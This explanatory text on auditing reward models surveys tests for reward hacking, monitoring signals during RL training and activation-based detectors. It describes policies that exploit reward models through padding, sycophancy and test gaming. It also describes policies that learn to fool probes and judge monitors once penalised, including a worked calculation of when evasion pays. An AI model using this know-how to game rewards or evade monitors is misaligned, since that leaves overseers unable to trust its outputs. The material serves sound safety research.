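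The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that their effect on the reward adds to the feature's own effect. The first assumption would fail if, for example, the rewriter inserted a new fact whenever it added a summary. The second would fail if the reward model penalised typos more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones.

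When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. They suggest that much of the apparent length bias comes from other differences between those answers. But in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. RATE is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

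But RATE can underestimate a feature's effect when the policy has trained against the reward model, because the second rewrite restores the rewriter's version of the feature rather than the policy's. If checkpoint B has learned a particular wording that the reward model overrates, the second rewrite would probably replace it with an ordinary summary. The auditor should delete features that can be removed without disturbing the rest of the output, and use RATE only for the others.

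Removing a feature from answers that have it can also have a different effect from adding it to answers that don't. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests both. It trains a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then adds the proposed feature to the losing answer and removes it from the winner. Even after the explainer was trained on the results of such tests, only 38% to 48% of its proposals moved the reward as expected in both directions. For GPT-4o without that training, the figure was 35% to 38%. An explanation that sounds plausible to a reader is therefore more likely than not to fail this two-way test.

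### Evaluator stress tests

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use edits to flag individual outputs automatically. They make five versions of an answer with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keep the length within 5%. They make another five by paraphrasing the content or extracting its main points while keeping the format. For each set, they subtract the average score from the original's score, and then calculate

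G = format change / (format change + content change)

They flag the answer if G is above 0.6, which means that format accounts for most of the score's sensitivity.

Before an edit is used, an automatic check tests whether its meaning is close to the original's and whether each version implies the other. More than 90% of edits passed. People who looked at samples agreed that the two versions were equivalent 87% of the time.

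The language-model data consist of 1,200 cases labelled by three people, from four tasks, two sizes of model, two training methods and two judges. About 17% were gaming, meaning that the answer had exploited the judge. The full detector, which combines the edits with two other signals, had a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that were gaming) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of all gaming that it found). Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the same 1,200 cases. Leaving out the edits lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so the edits helped, but most of the detector's performance came from the other signals.

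The detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of legitimate answers. Stricter checks on the edits cut this false alarm rate to 3.1% but lowered recall to 71.3%, and looser checks raised the false alarm rate to 14.8%. Even a 6.2% rate is a problem when exploitation is rare. If only 5% of a checkpoint's answers exploit the judge, a detector with the same recall and a 6.2% false alarm rate would be correct for only 40% of the answers it flags. It could still help an auditor choose which answers to read first.

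G can also mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a repetitive answer full of bullet points and headings has a format change of 0.31 and a content change of −0.12. The content change is negative because editing the content raised the answer's score. G is therefore 1.6, although Akter and colleagues say it lies between 0 and 1. If the changes were 0.1 and −0.2, G would be −1 and the test would miss an answer whose format had raised its score. Looking at the two changes separately avoids this problem.

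The edits work well only against exploits that depend on format. They caught 76% of those, but 14% of confident false claims, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of invented citations. They miss most false claims because turning a claim into a bullet point doesn't change what it says, and the judge still scores it as true.

Akter and colleagues also report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 labelled reinforcement learning episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other environments. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had already published the same results for the same number of episodes in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. The figures come from six detectors for things like unusual reward patterns or a gap between the reward and the real objective. None of their descriptions involves an edit, which in a stress test could mean slightly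 changing a simulation's physics to see whether a high reward disappears. The evidence for stress tests therefore comes from the 1,200 language-model cases.

### When an edit gives the wrong answer

An edit can remove more than the auditor intended. A closing summary may contain the only clear statement of a dose or a deadline, and raters who prefer the original would be responding to the missing fact. Automatic checks miss some of these cases. Akter and colleagues found 23 edits that passed their checks even though people thought the meaning had changed. On those edits, the gaming scores correlated only 0.31 with the human labels. The auditor should report such pairs of original and edited outputs separately instead of discarding them, since they show that some summaries are useful.

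Some features earn credit only in combination. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 to an answer that has both a confident tone and a cited source, but nothing for either alone. Removing either one costs 0.6, so two separate tests would appear to find 1.2 of credit. In a different case, an answer has two reassuring lines, and either is enough to earn the 0.6. Cutting one then costs nothing, just as a team with two good centers may hardly miss one of them. To detect both problems, the auditor can score all four versions and calculate

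interaction = reward(both) − reward(first only) − reward(second only) + reward(neither)

This is 0.6 in the first case, −0.6 in the second and zero if the effects simply add up. Testing every combination of ten features would require 1,024 versions of each answer, so testing only pairs that often occur together makes sense.

The auditor also has to think of a feature before removing it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose features that were common in high-scoring answers. They tested each proposal on edited pairs, kept the features that the reward model scored higher and a judge model rated lower, and asked for variations on them. For the final tests they used rewriters from three companies, so that one rewriter's style couldn't explain a result. On a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time, 10 of 17 candidates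 were confirmed on new prompts.

One of the ten was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics, which few auditors would have thought to list. The search also found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations, so Wang and colleagues tested invented details in answers about events that never happened. Adding these details raised the reward by an average of 2.5, but the judge preferred the answers with them only 16% of the time. Some preferences depended on the prompt. The reward model favoured lists when users asked for a how-to guide but not across a broad mix of prompts, so an average over all prompts could hide a bias. The judge in these tests was a language model, so people still need to confirm that the features are undesirable.

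Finally, the result depends on what the auditor puts in the feature's place. Deleting a summary also shortens the answer and may make it end abruptly, and either change could lower the reward. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) handles a similar problem in systems that look up documents before answering by masking the correct answer in the retrieved text and comparing the resulting loss with the loss from masking a random passage of the same length. An auditor could likewise cut an equally long piece of repetition from elsewhere in the answer and subtract the resulting drop in reward from the drop caused by deleting the summary.

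Another option is to replace B's summary with the kind of ending the starting model would have written, which is the closest equivalent of replacement level. Deletion measures the reward for having a summary at all, while replacement measures the extra reward for B's summary over an ordinary ending. If deletion lowers the score by 0.9 and replacement leaves it unchanged, B's wording earns no extra reward, and B gains only by including summaries more often.

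### Cutting the summaries from checkpoint B

In the invented audit, the auditor takes 500 of B's answers that end with a summary and deletes the summary. Some of these answers also have a reassuring last line, which might have accounted for part of the regression estimate, so the auditor leaves that line in place. The reward falls by an average of 0.9, which predicts that raters will prefer the originals 71% of the time. The raters split 50–50, with a 95% margin of 4.4 percentage points, so the summaries are padding.

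The test roughly agrees with the regression. The match isn't exact because the regression held length constant, while removing the summary also shortens the output. If the average summary has 40 words, the reward model's 0.15 per hundred words accounts for 0.06 of the drop, leaving 0.84 for the summary itself. This difference has little effect on the conclusion.

The raters' margin corresponds to about 0.18 in log-odds on either side of zero. The regression used 1,000 comparisons and had a margin of about 0.20. Edited pairs are more efficient because every pair differs in the feature under test, whereas many of the regression's pairs had a summary in both answers or in neither.

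This supports the regression's finding that summaries explain about 0.36 of B's gain in reward. Scoring the same 500 pairs with the second reward model would show how much of this effect is specific to the original reward model. The edit doesn't test the 0.30 that B gained from length, which is harder to test because the extra words are spread through the answer. The auditor would need a rewriter to shorten the answers, and RATE to correct for the rewriter's other changes.

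The developer might now subtract 0.9 from the reward of any answer with a summary and continue training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* why that could fail. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, and its answers became shorter as intended. But the answers also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. The policy had moved to another feature that the reward model overrated.

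Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction worked or merely shifted the problem, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers of a policy trained on the corrected reward. Among 30 published correction methods, they found none with enough reported evidence to tell which had happened. After changing the reward, the developer would therefore have to train a new checkpoint, measure summaries and other features, such as confidence and sycophancy, in its answers, and repeat the edits on those answers.

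## Watching for exploitation during training

After a developer corrects the reward for closing summaries, the policy may start exploiting something else a few hundred steps later. Human comparisons are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint, so monitoring a run mostly means using easily measured signals, such as reward and answer length, to decide when to collect more comparisons.

It is hard to predict when exploitation will start. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against flawed rewards in three settings. When the reward favoured agreeing with users, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging. When it favoured length, performance peaked early and then declined. On coding tasks, reward and performance diverged soonest, and performance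 fell below the starting model's.

Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If a signal has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With four such signals, it is 98%. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real figures are somewhat lower, but a developer still can't start a full audit every time a signal crosses its limit.

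### Cheap signals and their false alarms

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It recommends monitoring the policy's entropy, the spread of rewards and the KL divergence from the starting model, and setting a limit for each before the run. That advice suits runs in which the reward eventually collapses, but a padding policy's reward may keep rising until the run ends.

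High KL divergence isn't necessarily a bad sign. The policies trained in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the starting model than ordinarily trained policies did, and also won more comparisons. Severe overoptimisation can also occur under strict KL limits, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. The measure is also noisy. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), final reward did not rise steadily with divergence when the strength of the KL penalty varied. A sudden jump in divergence from one checkpoint to the next is more informative than a high level.

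Length gives similar false alarms. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, answers became 29% longer, yet the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.5% to 25.8%. In another, answers became 6% longer and the win rate rose from 22.9% to 35.6%. An alarm set at a 20% increase in length would have stopped the first run but not the second, although both had improved according to a judge model.

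When a policy loses diversity, its entropy falls, which means that it puts most of its probability on fewer possible next words. Its answers to the same prompt may also get nearly the same reward. Many training methods reinforce the answers to a prompt that score above the others, so similar rewards provide little training signal. But a policy that has learned to solve a maths problem will also give more similar answers. On prompts with a checkable answer, the auditor can see whether accuracy rose as diversity fell. A policy can also exploit the reward model without losing diversity, for example by adding a differently worded summary to every answer.

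The best signal of exploitation is a gap between the win rate predicted from the reward and the win rate among raters. This gap can be misleading when there are few comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a true win rate of 60% could easily appear as 52%.

### When to buy human comparisons

The number of comparisons needed depends on how much reward the policy has gained. The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to the case where raters see no improvement at all, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power:

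| Gain in reward since the reference checkpoint | Predicted win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 780 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 200 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 50 |

Developers should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed earlier one instead of the one just before it, because the predicted lead is larger and easier to disprove. They should also space the batches of comparisons by reward gained, since a fixed number of steps may produce a large gain early in the run and hardly any later. Waiting longer makes each test cheaper but wastes more training if the gain is false. In the invented audit, the developer could have bought 200 comparisons when the policy's lead over checkpoint A reached 0.4, halfway to checkpoint B. If raters had no preference at that point, the batch would have had an 80% chance of exposing the problem.

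A reasonable schedule for a chat model would be:

| When | Action |
|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Log mean reward, the spread of rewards within each prompt, KL divergence, entropy, length, the share of answers with each known feature, and the gain on a second reward model |
| Each further 0.4 of reward | Buy about 200 blind comparisons against the last checkpoint that passed |
| A cheap signal crosses its limit | Bring the next batch of comparisons forward |
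| The raters' margin of error excludes the predicted win rate | Pause the run and do a full audit |
| The developer chooses a final checkpoint | Buy fresh comparisons on new prompts |

The easily collected signals can't trigger an audit on their own, so a false alarm from one leads only to a batch of comparisons. The batches can also raise false alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate per batch, five batches have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the batch size needed at a gain of 0.4 from about 200 comparisons to 290.

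The developer should base limits for the easy-to-collect signals on earlier runs that turned out well. If there are none, the developer can use the variation between runs with different random seeds. The second reward model's rewards will usually rise too, so its limit should be a minimum share of the first model's gain. In the hypothetical audit, the second model showed a gain of only 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the first, so a rule requiring at least half would have made the next batch happen earlier.

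After one full audit, the developer can use the feature shares to estimate the known padding at every later checkpoint without new ratings. The invented audit found that the reward model overvalued a closing summary by 0.9 and each hundred words by 0.18. Multiplying each figure by the change in its feature and adding the results gives an estimate of 0.72 for checkpoint B. This method misses any feature that the audit did not list, so the developer should also log how much of the reward gain the listed features do not explain.

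### Stopping when the outcome falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic stopping rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. The program periodically evaluates each policy on a measure other than its reward, such as a benchmark. If the score falls twice in a row, the program stops the job and keeps the best checkpoint.

A simulator test of EvalStop used 200 training runs in each of five repetitions. In the main test, 80% of the runs used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 60% of those exploited their reward. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the exploiting runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rival rule, which stopped runs when their training loss leveled off, caught 38.3% of the exploiting runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off whether or not a run is exploiting its reward.

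These figures depend on how noisy and how frequent the evaluations are. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, on scores that fell by 0.10 to 0.30 in exploiting runs, EvalStop caught 88.9% and wrongly stopped 7.2%. With a standard deviation of 0.12, it caught 69.6% and wrongly stopped 14.0%. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because most runs had nearly finished by the time two declines could occur.

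The simulation also assumed one pattern of exploitation. In every exploiting run, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in every healthy run it kept rising apart from noise. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training records. Real outcomes can level off instead of falling, as the gold reward did in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. If a run's quality stays exactly level, three noisy scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Six evaluations have about a 50% chance of including two declines in a row, so EvalStop's decision would be close to random.

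The rule could also miss checkpoint B, because that checkpoint's outcome has not fallen. A rule that compares the actual gain with the predicted gain would detect it.

### Detectors that read internal representations

Before a reward model outputs a score, it turns the answer into long lists of numbers, called internal representations or activations. These can contain information that the score leaves out. Sports analysts have nothing comparable, since they can't observe what a scorekeeper is thinking when crediting an assist.

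In 2024 Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, built a detector from a reward model that compresses each answer before scoring it. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S its compressed representation and Y the human preference. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term keeps information that predicts preferences, and the second penalises keeping anything else. Answers that exploit the reward tend to lie far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space.

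Their alarm, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the policy's answers into clusters and measures the distance d from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer by the starting model. It then adds up

CSI = Σ (number of answers in cluster i) × dᵢ

Suppose 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, which gives an index of 50. If ten of them then move to a cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 45 + 80 = 125. The index is a sum, so checkpoints are comparable only if the auditor samples the same number of answers from each.

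Miao and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. When they trained the model against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, but it stayed much lower when they used the compressed one. For ground truth, they used GPT-4's judgements of which answers were overoptimised, based on a list of symptoms such as excessive caution and meaningless repetition. A reassuring last line is much subtler than those symptoms. The method also requires a compressed reward model, because the outliers did not correspond to exploitation in ordinary ones, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it detects exploitation with some delay.

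A follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a distance for each answer:

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

Here s is the answer's compressed representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the starting model's answers. With only one dimension, D would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. The detector flags an answer if, assuming a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers should be that far from the mean. The share of answers flagged serves as the alarm, and it should be about 1% for an unchanged policy. The pattern held for four models on 15 datasets, again with GPT-4's labels as the ground truth. As with KL divergence, a useful new kind of answer could also be an outlier.

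Beigi and colleagues trained a detector against an opponent. One policy, the Hacker, searches for answers that a fixed reward model overrates, while a small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker gains reward for fooling the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's new answers. Afterwards an ordinary policy trains on the reward

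reward × A^γ

where γ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one at 20% keeps 4%.

This formula works only if rewards are positive. If a flagged answer has a reward of −2, multiplying it by 0.04 raises the reward to −0.08. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so a developer using the formula has to choose one carefully.

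Beigi and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary training | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Code that games its tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Code that passes held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

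The ground truth for sycophancy was whether the model dropped a correct answer when the user disagreed, while the ground truth for code that gamed its tests was GPT-4's labels. The held-out tests are the most convincing measure because they don't depend on a model's labels.

They also compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits that had equally high rewards. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and the exploits 0.21. But the genuine answers came from the preference dataset, which also supplied the Auditor's positive training examples, while its negative examples came from the Hacker, so the Auditor may have learned partly to recognise where an answer came from. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or on length could detect the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between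 either of those and code gaming.

Huang and colleagues' real-time aligned reward model combines the policy's activations with its usual representation of the answer. After each training step, it updates a small part of itself to keep up with changes in the policy. They tested it on dialogue with policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters and on summarisation with one of 2.8 billion. On summarisation, the win rate rose from 75.3% with a fixed reward model to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another.

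This method corrects the reward but does not flag exploitation, and Huang and colleagues did not test it as a detector. The updates train the reward model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, labeled by its own scores. If it already overrates closing summaries, the updates could reinforce that error. Updating the model also makes monitoring harder. The updated reward model gave higher rewards than the fixed one, so a rising reward curve may partly reflect more generous scoring. An auditor would need to rescore every checkpoint with the same frozen copy of the reward model, just as sports analysts would want one scorekeeper for a whole season.

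### When the detector becomes part of the reward

Once a detector works, the obvious next step is to penalise whatever it flags. The policy then trains against the detector as well as the reward model, and it can increase its reward either by no longer using the exploit or by evading the detector.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a flaw that let it earn full reward without solving them. Their detectors included a judge model that read the answers and a probe, a small classifier that read the trained model's activations. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. When they used either detector to penalize exploitation, most runs still ended in it.

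Their figures explain why evasion pays. Code earned 0.5 for running and 3.0 for passing the tests, and a flagged answer lost 3.0. If the detector is right 90% of the time, the average reward for exploiting the flaw is

0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and gets a mistaken penalty 10% of the time, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest behaviour earns a higher average reward than exploitation as long as the detector catches at least 75% of exploits. If the policy finds an exploit that the detector catches only half the time, that exploit earns an average reward of 2.0, and training will favour it.

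Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that made mistakes at random. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy suppressed exploitation as well as or better than real detectors whose accuracy before training was 90% or higher. A policy can learn to produce the kinds of answer that a real detector gets wrong, but it can't do this with random mistakes because they have no pattern. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

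Keeping a second judge out of training did not fully solve the problem. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used as a penalty fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that had never influenced the policy fell by between 30% and 34%, though these estimates were very uncertain. The judges apparently shared weaknesses, much as reward models in an ensemble do.

A stronger penalty suppressed more exploitation but also led to more evasion. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training, without penalising them, stopped the policy from changing its activations to fool the probe. Exploitation continued, though, because the policy could still use mistakes that the probe had made from the start. Dropping flagged answers had no benefit with judges.

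Some results are encouraging. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a detector before training began, using examples of exploits written by another model. They used it to reduce rewards while a 20-billion-parameter model trained on coding problems. Exploitation stayed near zero in all three runs, even at twice the usual length, and the policies solved more held-out problems than policies trained without the detector. After training, the detector still recognised nearly all known exploits. *hacktrace* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a penalty based on a probe nearly eliminated exploitation.

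How the detector is used in training may explain part of the difference. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried adding the detector's score directly to the training loss, which gives the policy exact information about how to change its activations to lower that score. By the end of training, the detector no longer flagged known exploits. A reward penalty gives the policy much less information, but in Wong and colleagues' experiment the policy still learned to fool a probe.

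Knowing the exploit in advance probably matters more. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's examples covered the three flaws in their coding environment. A probe that Wong and colleagues trained on exploits from their own environment also suppressed exploitation much better than one trained on other data. Someone auditing a chat reward model rarely knows the exploits in advance, so the less encouraging results are the safer guide.

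The NBA's new rule on missed heaves shows the advantage of correcting the measure. Players still responded to their statistics, but the statistics now discouraged a useful shot less. Correcting what a reward model overvalues has the same advantage over penalizing the policy when it is caught, provided the correction doesn't push the policy towards another flaw.

### Which checks to keep out of training

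Training on a detector can be worthwhile. In a medical chat experiment, Wong and colleagues combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier training problems. Sycophancy fell to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, with no loss of performance. But a low alarm rate is weak evidence of success once the alarm affects the reward. Miao and colleagues' 2025 method, for example, can penalise the policy for the same distance that its alarm measures. The penalty will reduce alarms whether or not the answers improve, so evidence of improvement has to come from elsewhere. When GPT-4 compared answers to one set of prompts, those from the model trained with the penalty won 28.2% of the time and lost 24.2%, with the rest tied.

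A developer should therefore decide before the run which checks can help correct the reward and which to reserve for the audit. The second reward model, the feature shares and any detector can help correct the reward. The main human comparisons should be reserved for the audit, using separate prompts and raters whose choices never enter the preference data. If the developer later uses those comparisons for training, they should collect a new set for the audit.

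Using a check to choose between checkpoints also makes its result for the chosen checkpoint less reliable, even if the check is never used in training. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each gets its own 100 comparisons against the same baseline. The standard error of each win rate is 5 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 win rates will on average be about 9 points too high. The schedule therefore ends with fresh comparisons for the checkpoint the developer picks.

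In the invented audit, the developer could reasonably add a correction for closing summaries to the reward. The share of answers with a summary would then probably fall whether or not raters liked the answers any better, so that share would no longer be useful as an alarm. The developer should then collect the next batch of human comparisons sooner than planned.
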